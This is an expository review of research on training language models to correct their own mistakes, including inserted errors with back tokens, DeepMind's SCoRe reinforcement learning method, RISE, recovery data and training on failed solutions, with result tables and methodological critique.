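They then used the probe while the model was generating solutions. When the probe detected a wrong start to a sentence, the program deleted that sentence and the model tried again, up to ten times per problem. On the 23-operation problems, this raised accuracy from 78% to 80%, while training on inserted mistakes raised it to 95% at best. Beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and continues the most probable ones, did not noticeably improve accuracy with 16 or 32 candidates. Ye and colleagues concluded that detecting an error is easy and that correcting it is a separate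 skill. They suggest that the model has to revise its internal calculation to find another step, and that resampling does not cause this revision.

The evidence for such a sharp division is mixed. The probe was 99% accurate over all quantities, but it recognised only about 60% of the models' own first mistakes. Deleting and resampling worked much better when a perfect detector replaced the probe, so some of the apparent inability to correct mistakes came from failing to detect them.

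It is also unclear how much of the gain from training on mistakes came from self-correction. Training with the back token gives the models practice in judging whether a quantity is ready, which could improve their first choice of step. Self-correction could still explain the whole gain at a rate of 0.2, even with fewer than 0.3 retries per problem, because the model needs to fix its mistakes on only about one problem in seven. Blocking the back token at test time would help separate the two explanations.

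A biological experiment shows that the gain need not come from corrections. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, trained models to read the amino acids of short proteins from mass spectrometry data. They put wrong amino acids into up to 99% of the training sequences, followed each with a reflection token and the correct one, and masked the errors. With errors in 90% of the sequences, average precision over nine species rose from 71% to 79%. But the model used the reflection token in only 4.5% of test sequences, and only 12.7% of those reflections corrected an error. Corrections therefore affected well under 1% of sequences, far too few to account for the gain.

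Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to reduced overfitting, because the random errors changed the training text each time the model saw it. Reduced overfitting can't be the main reason in the maths experiment, where every problem was new.

### Corrections in pretraining and in fine-tuning

Most developers fine-tune a pretrained model. Ye and colleagues imitated this by pretraining a model on error-free solutions and then fine-tuning it on solutions with inserted mistakes. They tried full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and LoRA, which uses less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how much they can change the model. The table gives average accuracy over the 30 tests at a retry rate of 0.2.

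| Training | Unmasked | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 91.8 | – |
| The same, then LoRA of rank 4 | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| The same, then LoRA of rank 256 | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| The same, then full fine-tuning | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Pretraining on data with mistakes | 96.2 | 96.3 |

LoRA fine-tuning hurt at low rank and barely helped at high rank, although it used at least half as many training tokens as pretraining. With LoRA, masking made a difference of more than five points at rank 4. Full fine-tuning worked, but it doubled the total amount of training. The fair comparison is therefore with a model pretrained for twice as long on data with mistakes, and Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

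They "strongly discourage" fine-tuning as a way to teach correction and recommend putting the mistakes into pretraining. Their results support a narrower claim, that the obstacle is the size of the update rather than its timing. Late corrections worked as well as early ones when there were billions of tokens of them and every weight could change, though they point out that this takes a lot of compute. They also applied LoRA only to the embeddings and to two of the matrices in each attention layer. Extending it to the remaining layers might have worked better.

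Other tests also suggest that light training is not enough, though each has a weakness. *RetrySQL* (Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues, 2025) trained a code model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn questions into SQL, the language of database queries. LoRA training on data with inserted mistakes reached at most 50.1% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for training on error-free data. But the error-free training updated all the model's weights, so the gap may reflect a general weakness of LoRA on this task. In the protein experiment, fine-tuning raised average precision by only 1.5 points, and the fine-tuned model never used the reflection token.

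A model can also learn to predict corrections without learning to make them. In a small pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), training on verified corrections made a model better at predicting unseen corrections, but it did worse than a model with the ordinary training when it had to continue from a wrong step by itself. The pilot used few problems, and the untrained model already solved 86–92% of them, which left little room for improvement. Other fine-tuning, on reflective reasoning, later reduced the number of errors models missed.

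### Artificial and natural mistakes

In the maths experiment, the program could insert real mistakes because it had a record of which quantities were ready to be calculated. Ordinary solutions don't include that information, so Ye and colleagues tried two simpler methods that don't need it.

To make a *later-step mistake*, a program takes a quantity from later in the same solution, inserts it early and retracts it. The program does not need to understand the problem. At a retry rate of 0.1, average accuracy was 95.5%, slightly better than with true mistakes at the same rate (94.9%). At 0.5 it fell to 74.6%, far below error-free training, probably because many of the inserted steps are correct. In the example above, lines 1 and 3 do not depend on each other, so a solution could also begin with line 3. Inserting line 3 at the start and retracting it trains the model to reject a correct step,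 and this happens often at a high retry rate.

*Any-quantity mistakes* use any quantity from the problem that has not yet appeared in the solution. They need slightly more processing and worked less well, averaging 93.5% at best.

Raczkowska and colleagues tested mistakes made from later steps on a real task. GPT-4o wrote reasoning steps for 9,135 database questions, and the team inserted steps from later in the reasoning, each followed by a back token. After training all the weights, they measured accuracy on 1,534 new questions. Accuracy was highest at retry rates of 0.2 and 0.3, where it reached 58.7%, four points above training on error-free data. The other three rates also beat error-free training. The error margins cover repeated sampling from each trained model, not repeated training, so the ranking of the rates may be partly due to chance.

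To show that the model was really correcting itself, Raczkowska and colleagues measured its confidence. The model gave its chosen tokens lower probabilities before a back token than after one. This is weak evidence because the inserted mistakes were random, so a model that merely imitated them would also spread its probability over many possible wrong steps.

The clearest negative result comes from Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In 20% of the training solutions, they replaced each of one to four steps with a wrong step, the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They masked only the wrong step. Compared with error-free training, accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five points.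 On Sudoku, two models gained about ten points and the third, Gemma, gained nothing.

Wu and colleagues then gave the trained models unfinished solutions that ended in an error. Some errors came from the program that had made the training data, and others were natural errors made by a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Measure | Artificial errors | Natural errors |
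|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | corrected | 99% | 40% |

The artificial errors were not obviously unrealistic. Wu and colleagues took 100 solutions with natural multiplication errors from each model and used their program to generate 10,000 errors at the same point in each solution. For 95–99 of each model's 100 solutions, at least one generated error matched the natural one exactly. The artificial errors still differ in where they occur, because the program chooses the place at random, while a model goes wrong at steps that are hard for it and is likely to make the same misjudgement when it checks them. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the error in a quarter of cases.

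Inserted mistakes may have worked so much better for Ye and colleagues because they were of the same kind as the models' most common natural mistake, which a model can check for by looking back through the solution. Checking a multiplication, by contrast, is about as hard as doing it. Ease of checking cannot be the whole explanation, because a Sudoku move is easy to check and models failed to recognise mistakes there too. Ye and colleagues also trained on far more data. Wu and colleagues' settings allow for at most 41 million tokens, about a thousandth as many. Nobody has run the two methods at the same scale, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

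### Reflection in ordinary pretraining

Ye and colleagues assumed that ordinary text contains few corrections because writers delete their mistakes before publishing. If that assumption were fully correct, a model with only ordinary pretraining should hardly be able to correct itself.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, by Essential AI, tested this on 40 snapshots saved during the pretraining of OLMo-2, a family of open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each snapshot a question and a wrong line of reasoning, added the word "Wait," and let it continue. They used six data sets, for a total of 240 pairs of snapshot and data set. The snapshots corrected at least one example in 231 of these pairs when another model had written the wrong reasoning, and in 154 when the reasoning was their own.

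One success per data set is an easy standard to meet, and the researchers counted any right answer as reflection, including lucky ones. The trend over pretraining is more informative. When the errors were planted, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining (average correlation 0.76). When the errors were the models' own, the correlations were only 0.09 to 0.69. The test on the models' own errors was harder by design because it used only questions that every snapshot of the same size had got wrong, so it doesn't show by itself that natural errors are harder to fix. When models had to work out a program's input, they began to remark explicitly on errors earlier in pretraining than they began to correct them successfully.

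The researchers supplied the word "Wait," themselves. Pretrained models seldom stop to reconsider without prompting. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous reflection in about 0.6% of a pretrained model's answers to competition maths problems, although the model's internal activations already differed between reflective passages and others.

More recent models pick up the habit of self-reflection before any fine-tuning. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted the word "wait" in the output of open models at successive stages of training. OLMo-3 wrote it 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its main pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a further stage on selected data. For mid-training, the developers had added reasoning texts of the kind that contain such remarks.

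Kou and colleagues also planted arithmetic errors in partial solutions to see whether models would write "wait" after them. The OLMo-3 base model, which had not been fine-tuned, wrote it within two sentences after 47% of the errors and after 20% of correct steps. Its use of the word therefore had some connection with errors, but included many false alarms. Fine-tuning on reasoning texts introduced "wait" in 13 of 14 models whose base versions lacked it, so the word is much easier to teach late in training than the correction that Ye and colleagues tried to teach with LoRA.

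These changes in pretraining limit what we can conclude about today's models from the maths experiment. Ye and colleagues presented it as a search for principles, not as a recipe. It covers one kind of mistake, which is always marked by the next token, in models far smaller than current ones. It also compares data containing corrections with data containing none. Kou and colleagues found "wait" in the output of all four Qwen3.5 base models they tested, so developers who start from such a model are adding corrections to those already in its training data. The experiment did not test how much the additional corrections help.

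## Google DeepMind's test of training on self-written corrections

The cheapest way to get corrections for fine-tuning is to have the model write them itself, but this works only if the model can already correct some of its errors. In 2024 the evidence that models could do so was poor. Many papers had reported that models improve their answers when prompted to criticise and revise them, but Kamoi and colleagues reviewed this work and found no reliable evidence of such improvement on general tasks. Some experimenters had used the answer key to choose which answers to revise, as in the Reflexion test, so revision could not spoil a right answer. Others had made the first answers needlessly bad, for instance by putting unsuitable examples in the first prompt and good ones in the revision prompt. Prompting did work when an answer could be split into parts that were easy to check, such as a list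 of politicians born in New York. Results with a later model were still mixed. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), self-correction prompts changed DeepSeek-V3's scores by between −25 and +21 points, depending on the prompting method and the test.

Kamoi and colleagues did find that fine-tuning could teach self-correction, but many of the supervised projects had used over 100,000 examples of feedback, often from stronger models. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a model could learn to correct itself from its own attempts alone.

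### Two data sets of corrections

The team had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition problems from the MATH dataset twice. Between the two answers, they told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. They used the same wording every time, whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model had to decide for itself whether to change anything. In the data, the second solution directly follows this instruction, with no separate reflection in between.

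From these attempts, Kumar and colleagues built two training sets:

- The *STaR-style* set keeps the sequences in which the model's first answer was wrong and its second was right. The team sampled and fine-tuned for three rounds.
- The *Pair-SFT* set matches wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. The model need not have written the right answer in reply to the wrong one. The team fine-tuned on these pairs once.

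They also made an extended version of each set, adding pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model to keep right answers unchanged. The table gives results on 500 test problems, as percentages of all 500.

| Training | First try | Second try | Correction gain | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR-style | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
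| STaR-style, extended | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, extended | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Before Pair-SFT, the model fixed 23 wrong answers on its second try and spoiled 79 right ones. After Pair-SFT, it fixed 27 and spoiled 18, which raised second-try accuracy by 12.8 points. Of these, 12.2 came from spoiling fewer right answers. A model that always copied its first answer would spoil none, and the extended Pair-SFT model's scores were exactly those of such a model.

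The team measured how much each model changed its answer by taking the edit distance between the two answers (the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other) and dividing it by their combined length. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution, while the fine-tuned models made much smaller changes and often none.

Kumar and colleagues blame two problems. The mistakes in the training set stop matching those the model makes, and the model can easily do well on the training data by repeating its first answer.

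### Mistakes that go out of date

Fine-tuning changes which mistakes a model makes, but the training set still contains the old ones. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 word problems wrong, 40 by miscounting free items and 10 by misreading the question. After training on corrections of these errors, it gets 30 wrong: 10 by miscounting, 10 by misreading and 10 by rounding too early, which is a new error. Suppose also that it can now correct 50% of miscounts, 20% of misreadings and 10% of rounding errors. It would correct 20 + 2 = 22 of the 50 old mistakes, or 44%, but only 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 of its 30 current mistakes, or 27%. A test on the old mistakes would therefore greatly overstate how well the model corrects its own.

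During Pair-SFT, Kumar and colleagues found that the correction rate rose when the first answers came from the original model, with a slight rise even on problems outside the training set, but fell substantially when they came from the model being trained. Wu and colleagues' models had a similar weakness, recognising artificial errors but missing many natural ones.

The team saw the same pattern in programming with the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Pair-SFT raised the model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when it revised its own programs on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, its second attempts scored 1.8 points lower than its first. These two results are less directly comparable, because the repair test contains only faulty programs, so the model could not break a correct one, and its tasks come from the same collection as the training tasks.

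### Why repeating the first answer fits the data

Collecting new attempts from the current model removes the mismatch, but the model may still learn to repeat its first answer. Suppose a training set has 100 examples with yes-or-no questions. In 80 of them the first answer is right and the second repeats it, and in the other 20 the second answer corrects the first. A model that cannot tell which first answers are wrong can still learn that the second answer usually repeats the first. If it gives repeating a probability of 0.8 and changing 0.2, its average penalty is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50, compared with 0.69 if it gave each option 0.5. To reduce the penalty further, it would have to detect its errors, which is much harder to learn.

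In their main tests, Kumar and colleagues always took the model's most probable token, so the model in the example would repeat every answer, even though one in five training examples taught it to change its answer. This is a simplified picture of what may have happened with the extended Pair-SFT set.

If all 100 first answers were wrong, the same model would do best by always changing its answer. That may be why training on the plain STaR-style set made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones than before. The plain Pair-SFT set also had only wrong first answers, yet training on it made this error much less common. This is probably because a model can predict the right answer in these pairs from the problem alone, without using the wrong answer. A model that ignores its first answer and solves the problem again will usually reach the same answer as before.

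If a model fits the corrections better, that is therefore weak evidence that it can correct mistakes. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* found the same in its pilot.

### Reinforcement learning in two stages

Reinforcement learning trains on attempts from the current model, so the mistakes in the training data are ones the model still makes. Kumar and colleagues first tried a simple version that rewarded only the second answer. Accuracy rose on both tries, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answer on the second try.

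Two strategies can earn the same reward on the training problems. If a model gets 60 of 100 problems right at first and then corrects another 30, it earns 90 points. It also earns 90 if it learns to get 90 right at first and then repeats its answers. An ability to correct mistakes might help on new problems, but first answers memorised in training will not.

The team's method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), tries to make repetition less attractive. In its first stage, training maximises

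r₂ − β · KL(P(y₁ | x), P₀(y₁ | x))

where r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, x is the problem and y₁ the first answer. The KL term measures how far the probabilities of first answers under the model in training, P, have moved from those under the original model, P₀. A large β keeps the first answers almost as they were, so the model can earn more only by improving its second answers.

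The second stage rewards both answers and adjusts the second answer's reward according to whether it improves on the first. That reward is r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 10, fixing a wrong answer scores 11, repeating a right one scores 1, failing twice scores 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −10.

The table shows results on the same 500 MATH problems, including versions with parts of the method removed.

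| Training | First try | Second try | Correction gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| SCoRe with STaR-style SFT as its second stage | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |

SCoRe raised the correction gain by 15.6 points over the untrained model. Of these, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones (7 instead of 79). It corrected 29 wrong answers, six more than the untrained model. Because it also had fewer wrong first answers, the share it corrected rose from just under 10% to 14.5%. Its second-try accuracy was 2.6 points (13 problems) above the best first-try accuracy in the table, so most of its improvement over the untrained model did not depend on having a second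 try.

Each difference between the reduced versions amounts to a handful of problems. One version, which used STaR-style SFT after SCoRe's first stage, also complicates the case against SFT. It kept a correction gain of 2.2 points, as much as reinforcement learning achieved without that stage. Its overall accuracy was lower, but the model had not collapsed completely.

The programming results are clearer evidence for SCoRe. On HumanEval, accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first try to 64.6% on the second, and the model fixed about five programs for each one it broke. Its first-try accuracy was slightly below the 53.7% it scored before SCoRe training, so here the whole improvement came from the second try.

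### SCoRe on other models

DeepMind did not publish its code, so other teams have had to write their own. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared SCoRe with plain two-answer reinforcement learning on three open models. On MATH, SCoRe took Qwen2.5-1.5B from 61.9% on the first try to 63.9% on the second, while plain training took it from 62.1% to 64.0%. Llama3-8B's final scores were also almost equal, at 35.2% with SCoRe and 35.4% with plain training. SCoRe helped somewhat more with Qwen2.5-7B, whose final average over four tests was 37.4%, compared with 36.9% for plain training. Jiang and colleagues confirmed that plain training quickly makes the small Qwen model stop changing its answers, but preventing this brought little extra accuracy.

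SCoRe also barely improved error detection in their tests. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 14.3% of its wrong answers before training and 15.2% after.

In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that the first stage can fail altogether. They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had only been pretrained. Of its wrong second programs, 93% were nearly identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the two answers are almost the same, a penalty that keeps the first from changing also keeps the second from changing, and the reward in their runs fell towards zero. Training became stable when they first fine-tuned the model on second answers written by Gemini. SFT on corrections helped here because it taught the model to change its answer, which reinforcement learning could then build on.

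The habit of keeping right answers may also be limited to challenges like those in training. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with SCoRe and then showed them written arguments against an answer. When the answer was right and the argument wrong, Qwen kept the answer 49.6% of the time with SCoRe training and 53.4% without it. Gemma kept it 31.9% of the time with the training and 24.8% without. SCoRe had improved both models' first answers, but its training includes only a vague warning that there might be an error, never an argument for a wrong answer.

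Two later projects still found supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on corrections to be the weaker option. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), SFT produced only about a 2–4% increase in the share of errors that a 12-billion-parameter model fixed, and reinforcement learning reached that gain fairly easily. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports more robust self-correction when training starts with a preference method based on reinforcement learning than when it starts with SFT.

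### Repeated rounds of supervised training

Outdated mistakes are only part of the problem, and collecting new ones regularly would solve that part. In 2024, Qu, Zhang and colleagues, including Kumar, tried this in *Recursive Introspection* with a method called RISE. In each round, the current model answers a problem several times in succession, and a fixed prompt after each answer asks it to correct itself. The researchers then add a better next answer, either from a teacher model or the best of 16 samples from the model itself. They fine-tune the model on the result, giving more weight to answers with higher rewards.

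At test time, the model answers five times in succession without an answer key, and a majority vote picks the final answer. Voting alone raises accuracy, so a fair comparison is a majority vote over five independent first tries. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Source of corrections | First try | Vote, successive answers | Vote, independent answers |
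|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | untrained | 10.5 | 11.1 | 22.8 |
| | teacher, two rounds | 37.3 | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| Mistral-7B | untrained | 33.7 | 39.0 | 49.4 |
| | teacher, one round | 35.3 | 59.2 | 50.6 |
| | itself, one round | 36.8 | 39.5 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | untrained | 45.3 | 52.5 | 69.7 |
| | itself, one round | 65.6 | 73.8 | 80.7 |

With a teacher, successive answers beat independent ones for both models. The teacher's knowledge alone doesn't explain this, because when Llama2 was fine-tuned on the teacher's correct answers without the failed attempts, a vote over successive answers reached only 34.0%. RISE therefore refutes any general claim that supervised training cannot teach a model to improve on its earlier answers.

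Qu and colleagues' results do not refute Kumar and colleagues' narrower claim about self-written corrections. When the models wrote their own corrections, successive answers did worse than independent ones. Llama-3 improved greatly on the first try, but its gain from further tries grew by only one point. Mistral's gain shrank from 5.3 points to 2.7 (Qu and colleagues print it as 6.6, which does not match their own accuracy figures). They ran only one round of this version and expect more rounds to help.

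In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) ran ten rounds of training without a teacher model. They used 500 training and 500 test questions from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions. In each round, the model answered questions, wrote corrections and learned from those that turned a wrong answer into a right one. The loss covered only the correction tokens.

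In one variant, the original model supplied the first answers and the trained model corrected them. With Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, 29.4% of the first answers were right, and the corrections raised accuracy to 37.4%. In another variant, the trained model supplied the first answers too. Its best accuracy was 39.2% on the first try and 39.4% on the second. The first answers had improved even though they were never training targets, and the second try added almost nothing.

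The eight-point gain in the first variant may therefore come partly from the model knowing more answers. Repeated rounds raised accuracy even though the correction gain was lost, but they didn't produce a model that reliably improves on its own first answers, which was Kumar and colleagues' goal. The evidence is also weak because Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran each experiment only once and reported the best of the ten rounds on the test questions, which somewhat inflates the scores.

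Adding pairs in which both answers were right had fixed the STaR-style data in DeepMind's experiment, but here it lowered Phi-3-mini's best second-try accuracy from 39.4% to 35.6%.

### Corrections that respond to outside evidence

A model that has only its own first answer must work out whether that answer is wrong before it can correct it. In *World State Generator*, Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that SFT is enough when something outside the model provides this information. They trained models to repair agents' plans, which are lists of conditions to bring about, such as "the invoice has been submitted for payment". If the payment system refuses the invoice because it is still a draft, the agent's software records this, and the model rewrites the rest of the plan to add approval before submission.

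To collect examples, the team ran three open models of about 30 billion parameters on 226,316 tasks in simulated environments. The models wrote 775,180 repairs, and the team kept 31% of them. To be kept, a repair had to lead the agent to meet at least one condition, and it could not restate a plan that had already failed at the same point. About half of the repairs the team kept came from runs that never reached their final goal.

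Google DeepMind fine-tuned two of the models using LoRA on every attention and feed-forward layer, which covered more of the network than Ye and colleagues had. On seven benchmarks that were not used to make training data, success rose by 3.4 to 31.9 points compared with prompting the same model. The untrained model still wrote the first plans and the trained model wrote only the repairs after a failure, so the whole gain came from those repairs. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the share of runs that recovered from a failed step rose from 10.6% to 27.5% with Gemma 4. The trained model reworded the failed condition in 7% of its repairs, compared with 28% for the prompted model.

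This result refutes the idea that SFT on self-written corrections always collapses, but it doesn't contradict DeepMind's finding for the case DeepMind tested. Jeong and colleagues' model never has to decide whether to change a plan, because it is called only after a reported failure. It also doesn't write the first plans, so it cannot improve its score by writing better ones and leaving them unchanged. When the team included first plans in the training data, the model overfitted faster and lost some of its ability to plan.

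Their results even support the other half of DeepMind's explanation, that a model learns best from the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Models trained without any of their own repairs recovered less often in unfamiliar environments.

It is less clear why SFT worked here. The training examples combined outside evidence, a filter against repetition, and first plans written by a separate author, and Jeong and colleagues did not test these separately. The evidence was also sometimes wrong, since a language model usually judged whether a condition held. In a manual check of failed runs on two of the benchmarks, the model had wrongly judged a condition to be unmet in 20% of cases, triggering a repair the agent did not need.

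## Failed solutions compared with correct ones as training data

A correction takes more work to collect than a correct solution, because it requires a failed attempt and then at least one more try at the same problem. The extra work is worthwhile only if corrections teach a model more than fine-tuning on successes alone would. Several teams published such comparisons in 2026. One team added a recovery to each failure, while others trained on failed solutions with little change.

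### Recovery data without reflections

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, had models continue their own failed attempts. They used two open reasoning models from DeepSeek, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The training data came from 3,000 difficult maths problems with known answers. The procedure has four steps:

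1. The model attempts each problem eight times, and a program compares its final answers with the answer key.
2. The researchers cut each failed attempt off halfway and throw away the second half.
3. The model reads the problem and the remaining half, then continues from there five times.
4. The program checks the five results, and the researchers keep those that reach the right answer.

Each training example therefore begins with half of a failed attempt and ends with a correct answer. The researchers mask the failed half, add no reflection and do not mark where the failed attempt stops. If that half contains a mistake, the model has to find it without help.

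For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues trained one copy of each model on 6,000 of these examples and another on 6,000 complete correct solutions. The table shows first-try accuracy in percent. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Test | 7B, untrained | 7B, successes only | 7B, recovery | 14B, untrained | 14B, successes only | 14B, recovery |
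|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 53.0 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 66.6 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 34.7 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| Minerva (maths) | 37.6 | 46.7 | 47.8 | 43.8 | 47.4 | 50.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 56.4 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 59.0 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| GPQA | 49.1 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 57.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.4 | 35.0 | 36.5 | 48.3 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v4 | 38.4 | 40.5 | 41.2 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 54.2 |
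| Average | 42.7 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 52.4 | 55.0 | 56.4 |

The headline results compare the trained model with the untrained one, so they include the gains from training on successes alone. On Minerva, the smaller model rose from 37.6% to 47.8%, but success-only training reached 46.7%, so the recovery data added only 1.1 of the 10.2 points. Across all seven tests, success-only training raised the average by 2.7 points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger one, about two-thirds of the total improvement. Recovery data added another 1.4 points for each model.

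The rest of the advantage is small but consistent, with recovery data ahead in all 14 comparisons. But the comparisons involve only two pairs of trained models, and Chen and colleagues do not report repeating the training. A second run on the same data might give somewhat different scores.

Training on maths also improved programming. The larger model gained 7.0 points on LiveCodeBench, compared with 4.8 when trained on correct solutions alone. Chen and colleagues take the 2.2-point difference as evidence that a general ability to correct mistakes carries over to code. With 10,000 training examples, both kinds of data lowered the score on LiveCodeBench v4, which they suggest may be due to overfitting to maths.

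### What equal numbers of examples leave unequal

A recovery set gives the model more practice on hard problems than a success-only set of the same size, which might help even if the failed beginnings taught it nothing. Suppose the model solves an easy problem in all eight attempts and a hard one in only two. The success-only set can include eight solutions to the easy problem and two to the hard one. The recovery set gets nothing from the easy problem, but up to 30 continuations from the hard one (five for each of six failures).

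A better-matched baseline would use complete correct solutions to the same problems in the same proportions. An and colleagues ran such a control for LeMa's corrections, but Chen and colleagues do not report one. Their comparison may also be unfair to the recovery data, because the masking probably meant that the model trained on fewer tokens than it did with complete solutions.

It is also unclear how many of the examples contain a recovery. An attempt that goes wrong only near the end has a correct first half, and continuing from there is ordinary problem-solving. Such continuations are more likely to pass the final check. For example, suppose that 50 of 100 failed attempts contain a mistake by the halfway point, and that continuations succeed 10% of the time after a mistake and 40% of the time otherwise. Five continuations of each attempt would give 25 successes from the faulty halves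 and 100 from the correct ones, so 80% of the training examples would have no mistake to recover from. Researchers could measure what the failures contribute by also cutting correct solutions in half and training another model on new continuations of the first halves.

Chen and colleagues tested a later cut, three-quarters of the way through, on the smaller model. A later cut leaves more mistakes in the text, so it should help more if the main benefit is practice in recovering from them. The later cut raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 60.0%, but lowered it on five of the other six tests and left Minerva unchanged. On GPQA and LiveCodeBench v4, the model did worse than with success-only training. Chen and colleagues suggest that a late cut often leaves the model with a fundamentally flawed line of reasoning. It also leaves a shorter continuation to learn from, and the experiment doesn't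 separate the two effects.

They built training sets of 2,000 to 10,000 examples from the same pool of problems, using either correct solutions or recovery examples. With only correct solutions, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 35.3% at 8,000 examples to 30.0% at 10,000, no better than the untrained model. With 10,000 recovery examples, it reached 43.3%. They call the decline "scaling collapse" and attribute it to the lack of recoveries in the correct solutions.

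Another result from Chen and colleagues casts doubt on this explanation. Their 10,000 recovery examples included a second round, made by applying the procedure again where the first-round continuations had failed. Without the second-round data, accuracy was 40.0% in the test with 8,000 examples and 33.3% in the test with 10,000. Accuracy thus seems to decline with first-round recovery data much as it does with correct solutions, although they do not say whether they replaced the examples they removed. The second round supplied new text on harder cases, which may have mattered more than the recoveries. Such large swings between neighbouring set sizes also make the average advantage of 1.4 points at 6,000 examples less certain.

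With 10,000 training examples, mixing correct solutions and recoveries mostly gave the best results. A model trained on 4,000 correct solutions and 6,000 recoveries scored 62.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 60.0% for recoveries alone and 52.2% for correct solutions alone. On the same test, models trained on 8,000 recoveries wrote "I was wrong" more often than models trained only on correct solutions (88 times compared with 60), but the count doesn't show whether their answers improved afterwards.

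### Training on complete failed solutions

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, used complete failed solutions as training data, with no recovery and no masking. Their models were therefore trained to write solutions that end in a wrong answer.

Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model made by Alibaba, generated the solutions to maths problems and to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Tian and colleagues sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right, then took equal numbers of right and wrong ones, about 3,700 of each for maths and 8,700 of each for MMLU. They fine-tuned five student models on the right solutions, the wrong solutions or both, going through the data 20 times.

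The table gives average accuracy in percent for the students trained on maths. The general tests are MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Student | Maths, right solutions | Maths, wrong solutions | General, untrained | General, right solutions | General, wrong solutions | General, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 24.1 | 41.5 | 52.4 | 51.7 |
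| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 23.1 | 36.7 | 51.1 | 51.5 |

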